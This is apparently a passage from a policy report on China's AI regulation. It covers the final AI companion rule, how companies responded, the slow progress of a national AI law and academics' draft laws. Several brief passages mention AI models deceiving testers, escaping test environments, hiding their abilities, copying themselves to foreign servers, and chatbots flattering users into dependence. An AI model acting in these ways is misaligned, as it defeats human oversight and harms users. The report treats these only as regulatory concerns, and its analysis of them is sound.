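| Other companions for minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent up to 18 | Art. 14: parental consent up to 14 | Softer for older teenagers |
| Content for minors | No separate ban | Art. 8: bans content that may cause unsafe imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits | Stricter |
| Penalties | Art. 29: warnings, orders to correct, suspension | Art. 30: adds fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

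Most of the softer provisions correspond to objections raised publicly, which suggests that the consultation mattered, although officials may have had the same doubts themselves. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the CAC would weaken or drop the consent rule for training data. The CAC narrowed the scope with the word "continuing" and a list of exemptions, but it did not adopt Hong's three criteria and left the exact boundary open.

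AI Safety in China concludes that the final rule notably strengthened child protection. That is true for young children, and providers must now adapt their minor mode to different age groups. The changes for teenagers are more mixed. A 15-year-old can no longer have a virtual boyfriend, but can use other kinds of AI companion without asking a parent. The final rule also removes parents' right to have a child's conversations deleted.

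The rule also expanded some of providers' duties to adults. Article 8 now prohibits providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The list of banned political content grew too, with additions such as "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Party's version. The CAC thus began to regulate harm to users' minds and relationships while keeping all its control over content.

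The new fines go up to the maximum the State Council allows in departmental rules. A provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A higher range applies if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

The final rule dropped an aim in Article 3 of the draft, preventing "abuse and loss of control". The deletion is probably weak evidence of official views on AI that escapes its operators. Xi later used the same word for loss of control, *shikong*, in Shanghai, but in a rule about chatbot companions it most likely meant services getting out of hand.

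### How companies responded

In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down user-created characters on Doubao and Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps in China. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Tencent had already shut down such characters on its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Just Security reports that some people had modelled these characters on dead relatives and were now grieving for them again.

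The companies went further than they had to, since the rule did not ban companions for adults. Removing the characters was quicker than working out what "continuing emotional interaction" meant and building safeguards for it. ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where minor mode offers only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" verify a user's age. Many smaller apps carried on as before.

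Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment has no separate item for emotional dependence, the harm that prompted the rule. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the vague definitions. They want a risk test before launch, and protection that takes account of users' mental condition as well as their age.

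### How far the example applies to frontier risks

The companion rule is good evidence for Ng's argument. About ten months after TC260 named the risk in its second Framework, providers had binding duties to address it, and the CAC needed no new statute. The rule added questions to the existing system of assessments and filings, and required app stores to check that providers had complied. A foreign incident was enough to start the process. TC260's third Framework, which includes cases of models that deceive testers and escape from test environments, could lead to a binding rule as the second did for companions. On the same timetable, a draft would appear around the end of 2026.

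Rules on AI systems that resist human control would probably take longer to make than the companion rule did. The CAC was able to base the companion rule on existing laws about personal data and a regulation protecting minors online, but no comparable law deals with systems that resist human control. It also had years of practice in limiting children's screen time, while nobody has similar experience of testing whether a model is hiding its abilities.

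Companies could also comply with the companion rule by switching off one feature. Doubao, for example, is still a useful assistant without its custom characters. Removing a model's ability to find software flaws is harder, because the same skill makes it good at programming. The final rule exempts ordinary work and research tools, where dangerous technical abilities are most likely to appear.

Political pressure would be different too. Parents complain when they see that a child has stopped playing with friends. A model that could help with a bioweapon may harm nobody for years, so there would be no victims to demand a rule. The developers who would bear the cost of complying, however, are well placed to object.

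Chinese regulators often issue a broad rule, watch what companies do, and revise the rule later. This is reasonable for emotional dependence, because a weak rule does damage gradually and officials have time to improve it. If a model copied itself to servers abroad, they might not have a chance to fix the rule. A rule for that danger would need to require developers to start safety work before deployment, give people a reliable way to take over, and report serious incidents quickly. The draft rule on AI companions contained a version of each of these duties, for much smaller dangers, but the final rule dropped or weakened all three.

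## The national AI law: where it stands and how it would be passed

A national AI law could do things the CAC could not in the companion rule, such as set heavy fines and cover models that a company never offers to the public. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up work on such a law. By early December the law had not passed, and no official draft was public. Legislative plans and officials' statements show roughly how far the work has progressed, but the wording they use for a bill that is nearly ready often differs by only a word or two from the wording for one without a finished draft.

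### The AI law in the State Council's plans

The State Council publishes an annual plan of the laws and regulations it intends to work on, and the NPC Standing Committee publishes its own. These plans direct officials, but they place no duties on companies and do not commit the legislature to passing anything.

The annex to the State Council's plan for 2023 listed 17 bills due to go to the Standing Committee that year, each with a named ministry responsible for the draft. Another 34, including the "draft AI law", were only in preparation, with no ministry named. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) nevertheless reported that the bill would reach the Standing Committee in 2023, which did not happen. The State Council issued its next plan on 9 May 2024, according to gov.cn's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), and Geopolitechs (2024) reported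 that the AI law was again among the bills in preparation.

A bill in preparation may or may not pass within a few years. Of the 34 from 2023, the Standing Committee passed a law on national parks in September 2025 and one on hazardous chemicals that December. The telecommunications law and the pharmacists law were still in preparation in May 2026. Even one of the 17, the social assistance bill, did not get its first reading until June 2025.

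In 2025 the AI law dropped off the list, which named 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation (State Council General Office, 2025). Instead, a paragraph on science, education and culture ended with a promise to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI". That could mean one law, several laws or a few amendments. The office published an abridged text, so the full plan may have contained more.

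A July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, may explain the change. Wang said there was no need to exaggerate AI's risks and that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. He mentioned Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which is often blamed for holding back the country's car industry. According to Geopolitechs, Wang wanted officials to begin by interpreting existing laws flexibly, for instance on the use of copyrighted works to train models. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses such as self-driving cars, and the legislature could fill urgent gaps with short laws or amendments. A general AI law would cover only the basic questions common to the whole field. The Standing Committee followed this approach in October 2025, when it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity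 Law.

The State Council's 2026 plan, released on 11 May, was more ambitious. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes its promise to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. The word "comprehensive" (*zonghexing*, 综合性) was not in the 2025 sentence, and it suggests a return to the idea of a single statute. But the State Council also promised faster work on separate subjects, which MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists as data, computing power, algorithms, property rights in data, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main applications of AI.

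### Review "as circumstances allow"

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), published the same day, is the better guide to timing because the committee controls its own agenda. The plan scheduled 15 bills for continued review in 2026 and 19 for a first review, none of them on AI. AI's healthy development came at the end of a list of preparatory projects, after 22 individually named laws, and was grouped with the broad subjects of taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. The committee asked "relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting, and said it would arrange a review "as circumstances allow" (*shiqing*, 视情).

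The committee therefore expected work on a text during 2026 but did not commit to reviewing one. It did not name a bill or say who should write it. It could take up a bill if the drafters finished early, but it set them no deadline.

The same plan allows the committee to review bills outside its list when Party decisions require them, including for national security and for "new productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. AI could qualify on both grounds, so the law's status could change suddenly. The Party's leaders also approve the five-year legislative plan (NPC Observer, 2023), so the AI law's low position reflects their priorities as well as the legislature's. The current five-year plan has 130 projects in its two highest categories and runs until the committee's term ends in 2028.

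NPC deputies submitted five motions for an AI law at the annual session in March 2025, according to the Standing Committee's annual work report (2026). By comparison, the law on overseas Chinese got 11 motions and was due for its first review in 2026. Xinhua's article on the two plans for 2026, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), mentioned subjects including road traffic, teachers and childcare, but not AI.

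### Research, advance, accelerate

Officials spoke about AI legislation repeatedly during 2026.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | Strengthen legislative research |
| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | Accelerate research |
| 11 May | State Council, in its annual plan | Accelerate and advance comprehensive legislation |
| Late May | Wu Zeng, vice minister of justice | Accelerate research on comprehensive legislation, and advance it |
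| 31 July | Jiang Yi, NDRC spokesman | Accelerate the legislative process of the AI law |
| 23 October | Party commission for cyberspace affairs, in a five-year plan | Advance basic legislation |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department | Accelerate and advance basic, comprehensive legislation |

"Researching" (*yanjiu*, 研究) a law means studying whether and how to make it. "Advancing" (*tuijin*, 推进) it means moving the project forward, but speakers can use the word at any stage before the vote. "Accelerate" (*jiakuai*, 加快) means little without the verb that follows it, because a ministry can "accelerate research" for years.

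The wording grew firmer between March and July, but not steadily. China Central Television reported that Wu Zeng brought back the word "research" two weeks after the State Council had promised to accelerate the legislation itself. Jiang made the strongest statement of the year when he referred to "the AI law" as a bill with a legislative process under way, as quoted in Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). In October the commission went back to plain "advance" in a plan summarised by Beijing News' *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026).

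The statements may differ more because of who made them than when they were made. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) notes that the Justice Ministry's duties include planning legislative work and organising the drafting of laws. The ministry's officials therefore have good reason to avoid promises they may have to keep. The NDRC promotes the AI industry and does not control the legislative timetable, so a confident statement from it is weaker evidence of progress than a similar one from the Justice Ministry would be.

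Officials used other verbs for legislation that was close to completion. In March, Zhao promised to "enact" a law on state-owned assets, and He Rong promised that regulations on airspace management would come out that year. *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (Qi Qi, Xinhua, 2026) reports that the government had submitted a finance bill and a revision of the road traffic law by mid-September. The vice minister who announced this cited them as examples of the 37 projects the justice ministry had finished reviewing, and did not mention AI.

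Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Chinese-language *Global Times* (2026) in March that AI legislation was a global problem and that lawmakers needed to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it. His remarks suggest that they had not yet decided how to do so.

### What "healthy development" signals

Since 2025, the State Council's plans and the Standing Committee's plan have used the phrase "healthy development" wherever they mention AI legislation. The phrase presents growth as the law's aim and safety as a condition for good growth. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and safety.

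The Third Plenum treated AI oversight as a matter of public safety. The State Council's 2025 legislative plan put AI legislation in its paragraph on science and culture, although it also had a paragraph on national security. Wu Zeng likewise put the AI law under scientific and technological innovation. The Party's instruction to oversee AI safety and the government's plan for an AI law may therefore be separate projects. One statute could serve both purposes, but a drafter working only from the legislative plans would probably begin with access to data, support for research and clearer liability.

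The phrase is compatible with strict duties, since a developer whose model caused a disaster would hardly be contributing to healthy development. But it means supporters of a costly safety test would probably have to argue that the test would benefit the industry.

Wang Ruomeng's statement contains the only specific safety commitment in this group. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the NDRC promised safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle, in addition to the comprehensive law, which Wang wanted as the main framework of the legal system for AI.

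A model's life cycle starts with design and the choice of training data, continues through training, testing, release and updates, and ends when the developer withdraws the model. Standards for every stage could cover the months when a company trains a model and uses it internally, which the CAC's filing system largely misses. They would also reverse regulators' choice in the final companion rule to start safety requirements only at deployment.

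However, Wang did not say whether the standards would be mandatory. Framework 3.0 already contains voluntary advice of this kind, and more voluntary advice would change little for a developer that chose to ignore it. Wang also did not mention loss of control or weapons. The promise is most useful to people who want early testing, because they can now cite it when they propose a standard.

### The remaining steps

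The 2025 plan describes how ministries prepare a bill, and the Legislation Law governs what happens after they submit it. An AI law would normally go through these steps:

1. One or more ministries write the bill. They consult every department whose responsibilities it affects, and they need the agreement of the offices in charge of staffing, licensing, finance or tax if it touches those subjects.
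2. The Justice Ministry reviews the text and may return it for more work. It also tries to settle disputes between departments, if necessary by taking them to more senior officials.
3. The State Council approves the bill and submits it to the Standing Committee. Officials refer major questions to the Party's Central Committee along the way.
4. The Standing Committee reviews the bill, usually at three separate sessions. Two are enough if there is broad agreement, and one may do for a simple change.
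5. Between readings, the committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment.
6. The committee votes. The bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those present, and the president then signs it into law.
7. The State Council, ministries and standards authorities write the detailed rules.

The first two steps could take the longest. For example, if the drafters wanted to require developers to get a licence before training the largest models, they would need the licensing office to agree, and the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC might each want to issue the licences. But there are ways round a deadlock. The Justice Ministry can organise the drafting itself when the Party leadership considers a law important and urgent. The legislature's own committees can also write bills, as they did for the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law.

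A new AI law would probably need three readings in the Standing Committee, since it would cover far more than an amendment does. According to the committee's report, all six new laws it passed in the year to March 2026 went through three readings, while eight of the 14 existing laws it amended, including the Cybersecurity Law, needed only two. The bill on national development planning had its first reading in April 2025 and its third in December, before going to the full NPC in March. The social assistance bill moved more slowly, with eight months between its first and second readings.

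Companies and safety researchers would first be able to read the official text when the draft is published, and they could then see whether it includes any duty on frontier risks. Chinese citizens and organisations do comment on draft laws. By early September 2026, the committee had put out draft laws for comment 30 times that year and received 186,000 suggestions, according to Workers' Daily's *制定托育服务法等已推进或列入今年立法工作计划* (2026). Most of the changes to the companion rule weakened it, so a strong safety clause in the first draft might not survive the consultation.

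Implementing the law would take more time after the vote. The statute might require "safety assessments" but leave regulators to decide which models need one and what counts as a pass. The government planned to submit a revised mineral resources law in 2023, and the regulation for implementing it took effect only in 2026. Officials writing tests for deceptive AI would have much less experience to draw on than regulators of an old industry like mining, although they could save time by preparing the standards while the legislature was still reviewing the bill.

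### Sector by sector, or one law

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends the gradual approach in the Legal Daily interview. Zhi wants China to keep making rules for particular uses and to pass a unified AI law when the time is right. Short rules, made quickly, have already dealt with practical problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. Industries use AI so differently that a law meant to cover everything could end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, legislators can learn what works from court cases, local laws and trial schemes.

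For Zhi, the right time for a comprehensive law depends on three things:

1. how well lawmakers understand the way AI itself develops and changes
2. how well they know its uses in industry, so that they can decide what to regulate and how strictly
3. how firmly they grasp the existing rules and the way regulators apply them

China is probably closest to meeting the third condition, after more than three years of reviewing chatbots. The first is much harder to meet, because the most capable models change faster than a bill can pass through three readings. Zhi gives no test for deciding when lawmakers know enough, so an official who opposed the law could always say the conditions had not yet been met.

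Courts cannot learn from a loss of control over AI in the way they can learn from many disputes over facial recognition. Frontier models also do not belong to any one sector. The same model may write software for a bank, answer questions about viruses and help its developer build the next model, so banking and health care regulators would each see only a small part of what it can do.

Scholars who want a statute sooner have published full drafts, and Zhi gives one of the better arguments for their position. His priorities for the next three to five years include raising the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank "at the appropriate time", so that they carry more authority and regulators can enforce them better. He also wants the law to separate the liability of developers, providers and users. A higher rank would also remove the cap on ministries'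 fines and give regulators a firmer basis for assessing models that the public never uses.

In the same interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, responds to the worry about empty principles. Dai says the law should concentrate on a framework: the values and interests that everyone in the AI industry must respect, and the bodies and procedures that decide each kind of question. Such a law could create a duty to test dangerous models, give one agency the power to enforce that duty, and leave the tests to technical standards. But it might do very little until the standards existed. The Cybersecurity Law's article on AI imposes no duty on any company, although Zhi calls it a solid legal basis for keeping the technology controllable.

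The State Council plans to work on a comprehensive law and narrower legislation at the same time, so the choice between them is less stark than the debate suggests. It could also take a middle course by issuing an administrative regulation, which ranks below a law but above departmental rules. Such a regulation could carry heavier penalties than departmental rules and would not need three readings in the legislature. The English excerpts from China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) describe Zhi's proposal as lifting the rules above "administrative regulations", which would leave only a law. But the Chinese original uses *guizhang* (规章), the word for departmental rules, so an administrative regulation would already be a step up. Officials' word for "legislation", *lifa* (立法), can also cover such a regulation, though Jiang's reference to "the AI law" and the Standing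 Committee's listing both point to a statute.

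## What legal scholars' draft laws say about dangerous AI

The government has not published a draft of its AI law, but four groups of academics have written full drafts. These have no official status, but they show in detail what a Chinese statute might contain. They differ most over whether the developer of a dangerous model would have to deal with the state before training it, after a regulator has singled it out, or not at all, as with some models that anyone can download.

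### Who wrote the drafts

| Draft | Published | Lead authors | Size | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASS model law | August 2023 (version 1.0) to June 2025 (version 3.0) | Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | 73 articles in version 1.0 | Licences for AI on a "negative list" |
| 2024 draft | March 2024 | Zhang Linghan and six colleagues | 96 articles | Extra duties for "critical AI" |
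| Nanjing draft | April 2026 | Chen Kun and colleagues at Nanjing University | 13 pages | A short basic law, with details to follow |
| Zhejiang draft | September 2026 | Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes | 99 articles | Matching an AI's abilities to its tasks |

The CASS model law has the clearest link to official drafting. CASS is a state research institution, and Zhou is deputy director of its office for cyber and information law. The drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). They came from 20 academies and universities and one company. Hong Yanqing, who commented on Framework 2.0 and the companion rule, is among the 30 people named in Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. But the model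 law is not CASS's agreed position. Zhi Zhenfeng, who also works there, told Legal Daily that narrow rules should come before a unified law.

Six of the seven people who wrote the 2024 draft teach law at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at CAICT, the MIIT think tank that organised the industry's safety pledges. Cheng's position gives the group a contact in the ministry's network, but not a mandate from the ministry. Comparable ties are harder to find for the Nanjing and Zhejiang groups.

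### The CASS model law: a licence before training

A negative list for AI covers products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a licence. Everything else needs only a filing. In DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation organised by Concordia AI, a new regulator, the National AI Office, would draw up the list. The office would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, stole or misused it.

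The system would work in these steps:

1. Before starting research and development on anything on the list, a company applies for a licence. It must show that it has safety specialists, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and technical means of keeping the AI controllable. The person in charge must be a Chinese citizen.
2. The regulator checks the paperwork within 10 working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible extension of 10 days.
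3. The company applies again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks.
4. After a major safety incident or repeated violations, the regulator can suspend the licence, and revoke it if the problems continue.

The first step would close the largest gap in China's existing rules, because the licence would cover a model from the start of its development, even if the company never released it. A laboratory that wanted to repeat OpenAI's July 2026 test would already be under supervision if its model was on the list.

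It is uncertain whether the experts' draft AI law would treat large general-purpose models as high risk. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI calls the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high risk. The National AI Office could list every large general-purpose model, or only medical devices and self-driving cars. The office would also have to judge a model's dangers before the model existed.

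Article 43 applies to all foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, whether or not they are on the list. Developers would have to manage risks to national security and the public, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a yearly report on social responsibility. They would also have to cut off customers who seriously broke the law. The supervisory body appears to be modeled on Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires the largest internet platforms to set one up. Article 43 does not require developers to run any particular test, though the outsiders might notice if a developer was ignoring alarming test results.

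Providers of AI on the list would also have to ensure that people can intervene or take over whenever it is running. After a safety incident, providers would have to act at once, inform users and report to the authorities. If the fault arose during development, the developer would have to suspend or withdraw the product until the danger had passed.

The fines are far larger than any a ministry can create by itself. For serious violations they reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible could each owe up to a million yuan. The fine for working without a licence is weak against companies with little revenue, because the drafters tied it to revenue alone. A young laboratory with annual revenue of 100 million yuan would risk at most 4 million, much less than it costs to train a frontier model, and the order to stop work would hurt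 it more than the fine.

Zhou's team kept the negative list in both later versions while adding benefits for industry. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, the changes in version 2.0 included an expert ethics committee and tax breaks for spending on AI safety. Version 3.0 has incentives for open-source AI and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. It also protects whistleblowers, which could matter as much for frontier risks as formal inspections, because employees are likely to be the first to know if a company hides a bad test result.

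### The 2024 draft: duties after a regulator steps in

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would not create a general licensing system. Companies could develop AI without a licence unless another law required one. Stricter duties would apply once a regulator designated a system as "critical AI". This category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above certain levels of computing power, parameters and use.

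| | CASS model law 1.0 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before developing or offering listed AI (Arts. 23–24) | Only if another law requires one (Art. 49) |
| Large models | Outside supervisory body and yearly report (Art. 43) | Critical AI above a size threshold (Art. 50) |
| Checks before release | Security testing (Art. 33) | Risk assessment by the company or a third party (Art. 42) |
| Human control | People can take over listed AI at any time (Art. 50) | Users can supervise critical AI effectively (Art. 55) |
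| Incidents | Fix, inform users and report (Art. 34) | Report major incidents, and any involving critical AI (Arts. 43, 56) |
| Open source | No exemption | Free open-source AI is exempt (Art. 95) |
| Regulator | New National AI Office (Art. 12) | Existing departments, with a body to coordinate them (Arts. 58–59) |
| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue (Art. 82) |

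A company with critical AI would have to register it within seven working days of hearing from the regulator. It would then need a safety department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and would have to assess risks at least once a year. Regulators could also carry out random inspections and run their own tests.

Designation is the weak point, because the articles on critical AI do not require a developer to report that its model has passed the size threshold. The regulator would have to find out for itself. Article 95 also excludes "AI scientific research activities" from the whole law, and a laboratory testing how well an unreleased model could hack might argue that this exclusion covers its work.

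All developers and providers would have to assess an AI system's risks before offering it, even if the system is not critical. The assessment would cover bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, security risks, ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the danger. A regulator could read "security risks" to include help with weapons, but a company could also complete the assessment without considering such help.

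Article 77 is more direct. It would require developers of "general AI" to make it safe through "value alignment and other technical means", test it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator. Alignment means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want, and many loss-of-control scenarios start with a failure to do this. The article's reach depends on what "general AI" means. The American research centre CSET, which published the English translation, points out that the Chinese term (*tongyong rengong zhineng*, 通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI with human-like abilities. The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Today's leading chatbots would fit that definition, but an official who took the term to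 mean artificial general intelligence might conclude that no existing system qualified.

The draft also shifts the burden of proof to providers of critical AI, who would have to pay for damage it causes unless they can show they were not at fault. A person or company that knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing could owe punitive damages in serious cases. These rules would give developers a financial reason to act on bad test results, but also a reason to avoid tests that might reveal risks.

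### Shorter and lighter: the Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts

Chen Kun wants four AI laws instead of one: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The Nanjing draft is the basic law, so it leaves most details to other texts. According to AI Safety in China, Article 25 would ban uses including terrorism, harm to national security, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 names high-risk activities, mostly by sector, such as health care, finance and the courts.

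One part of Article 26 covers AI systems whose capacity for automated decisions, "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion", among other things, may trigger systemic risk. A model that copied itself to foreign servers would seem to qualify, although the mention of social mobilisation and deep synthesis suggests the drafters were thinking at least partly of information spreading online. Developers, providers, deployers and users would each have their own duties. Chen's planned risk statute would presumably have to define the tests those duties involve.

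Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the Zhejiang group cut its draft from 174 articles to 99 in five rounds of revision. Scholars who spoke to Caixin said the draft protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about overlapping compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms.

The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia told Red Star News that AI's risks may come from a mismatch between capability, intelligence and task, and that simply restricting AI won't solve the problem. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, sets out the same theory. It lists loss of control among people's longer-term fears and warns against basing the law on "risk anxiety", because that treats dangers from different stages of the technology as if they would all arrive at once.

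The theory suits some frontier risks better than others. An agent that can transfer money but has poor judgement is clearly mismatched with a job in a bank's payments department, so a regulator could keep it out. Matching systems to tasks helps less with deliberate misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist excellent laboratory advice may be doing its task well.

### One open-weight model under the four drafts

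Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a general-purpose model and plans to publish the weights for anyone to download for free. Shortly before release, its engineers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help.

Under the CASS model law, the company's obligations depend on whether the negative list covers such models. If it does, the company would have needed a licence before development began, and the discovery might well require a new one. Human control would then be a problem, because the company cannot guarantee that people will be able to take over copies running on strangers' computers, and it cannot withdraw those copies after an incident. The regulator would have to forbid the release or interpret the takeover rule less strictly. If the list does not cover the model, the company would not need approval, but it would have to test the model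 and set up the outside supervisory body. It would have to file within 10 working days after release, by which time thousands of people could have the weights.

The 2024 draft would require nothing of the company as the publisher of the weights, because Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI. The size threshold, the alignment duty and the fines would not apply. If the company instead kept the weights secret and sold access to the model, it would have to assess the risks first, and it would take on the duties for critical AI once the regulator had designated the model. The draft would therefore regulate open models less strictly than closed ones, even though nobody can recall published weights, while a developer can switch off a closed model. Concordia AI and Z.AI advise the opposite in their guidance on open-weight models. Article 95 would also turn a gap in the existing regulations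 into a deliberate exemption.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. The drafters wanted to encourage sharing, and many open-source developers are students or small teams who could not afford a safety department. A narrower clause could have protected these developers while still covering models above the size threshold.

Under the Nanjing draft, the company's model might count as high-risk because of its capabilities. The developer would then have duties, but would probably have to wait for later rules to learn which tests to run. The Zhejiang drafters want fewer procedures before launch, so they would be unlikely to require a CASS-style licence. Their theory could still justify limits on a model whose hacking ability far exceeded what its intended tasks required.

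### Signs of influence on official texts

China has relied on academic drafters before, with mixed results. Citing an interview with Zhou Hanhua, one of the scholars involved, Graham Webster recounts in the DigiChina forum that a government office asked a team to work on personal data protection. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. By the time the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, technology and the law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text was visible in it. Wang and colleagues cite the same interview as evidence that experts substantially shaped that law. Both accounts could be true if the scholars' advice influenced the law even though little of their wording survived. Wang and colleagues are not neutral, though, since all five names also appear among the drafters of model law 3.0.

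It is hard to show that any safety provision has moved from a scholars' draft into an official AI text. The 2024 draft called for visible and invisible labels on AI-generated content a year before the government issued its labelling rule, which requires both. But the scholars were probably building on the regulators' work, because the deep synthesis rule had already required providers to label AI output from January 2023.

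The same caution applies to risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These appear in the CASS model law and the 2024 draft, and Xi called for them in April 2025. But the Cybersecurity Law has had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response since 2017, so any Chinese lawyer or official writing about a new technology would probably use the phrase.

The closest official parallel on open source is a draft regulation to promote the AI industry in Hangzhou, where Zhejiang University is based. The city published it for comment in August 2026, with a separate chapter on openness. The draft proposes a graded safety assessment for open-source AI and relief from liability for open-source data, according to *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026) in the local newspaper Meiri Shangbao. The graded assessment would be more careful than the 2024 draft's blanket exemption. There is no evidence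 that the city's planners took the idea from any of the scholars.

The scholars may have influenced opinion more than legal wording. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a joint forum with contributors from both the CASS and Zhang teams. The editors introducing it wrote that support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

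In September 2025, Geopolitechs wrote that academics were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had become much more cautious, and that many of the academics' discussions seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". In April 2026, the month of the Nanjing draft, two state media articles argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law or that a systematic one was "not advisable". That month, Zhang Linghan wrote in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that China's approach stood out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems rather than for a single overarching law.

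In May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, which was closer to what the drafters had been asking for since 2023. This weakens the claim that their proposals have no influence, but it does not show that they caused the change, and the promise did not mention licences or large models. Comparing an official bill with the drafts would be a better test of their influence, particularly if the bill required developers to get a licence before training or to align general-purpose AI, because China's existing AI rules contain no obvious precedent for either requirement.

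## Growth, rivalry with the United States and divided authority as obstacles

Legal scholars can easily put a licensing rule for dangerous AI into a draft law, but a minister who wanted the same rule would have to win over colleagues responsible for economic growth, experts who rank loss of control over AI below data leaks as a risk, and several other ministries that claim authority over AI. Competition with the United States strengthens the case against strict rules, though talks with Washington and China's ambitions abroad also give Beijing reasons to adopt some.

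### The priority on growth

AI Plus is the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, NDRC officials said they would deepen it during the 2026–30 five-year plan to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). At the same press conference, Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.

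Wang combined that promise with relief for companies. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that the government will use transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier for AI companies, and will set up regulatory sandboxes industry by industry. The five-year plan also proposes "triggered" regulation (*chufashi jianguan*, 触发式监管), in which officials generally leave a new business alone until it crosses a set threshold.

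Transition periods make sense for a hospital that has to adapt its diagnostic software, but they are riskier for frontier AI because a developer given a year to comply could release several more capable models in that time. Triggered regulation could work better if the trigger were a dangerous ability found in testing, as with the Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines, rather than actual harm.

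Local governments have even stronger reasons to favour growth. They offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city leaders. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders' superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. An official who delayed a local company's model would hurt jobs, growth and innovation, and would get little credit for preventing an accident because nobody would have seen it. Central and local governments also want shares in AI start-ups, and DeepSeek is already partly state-owned. As a shareholder, the state would share the losses from a suspended release, but it could also press a company to be careful without waiting for a new rule.

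China's own record is the best evidence that growth does not rule out regulation, because early rules did not stop its developers from keeping up and, at times, leading. The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final version took effect in August 2023, while Chinese companies were still rushing to build rivals. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-contributors, points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all emerged under this system.

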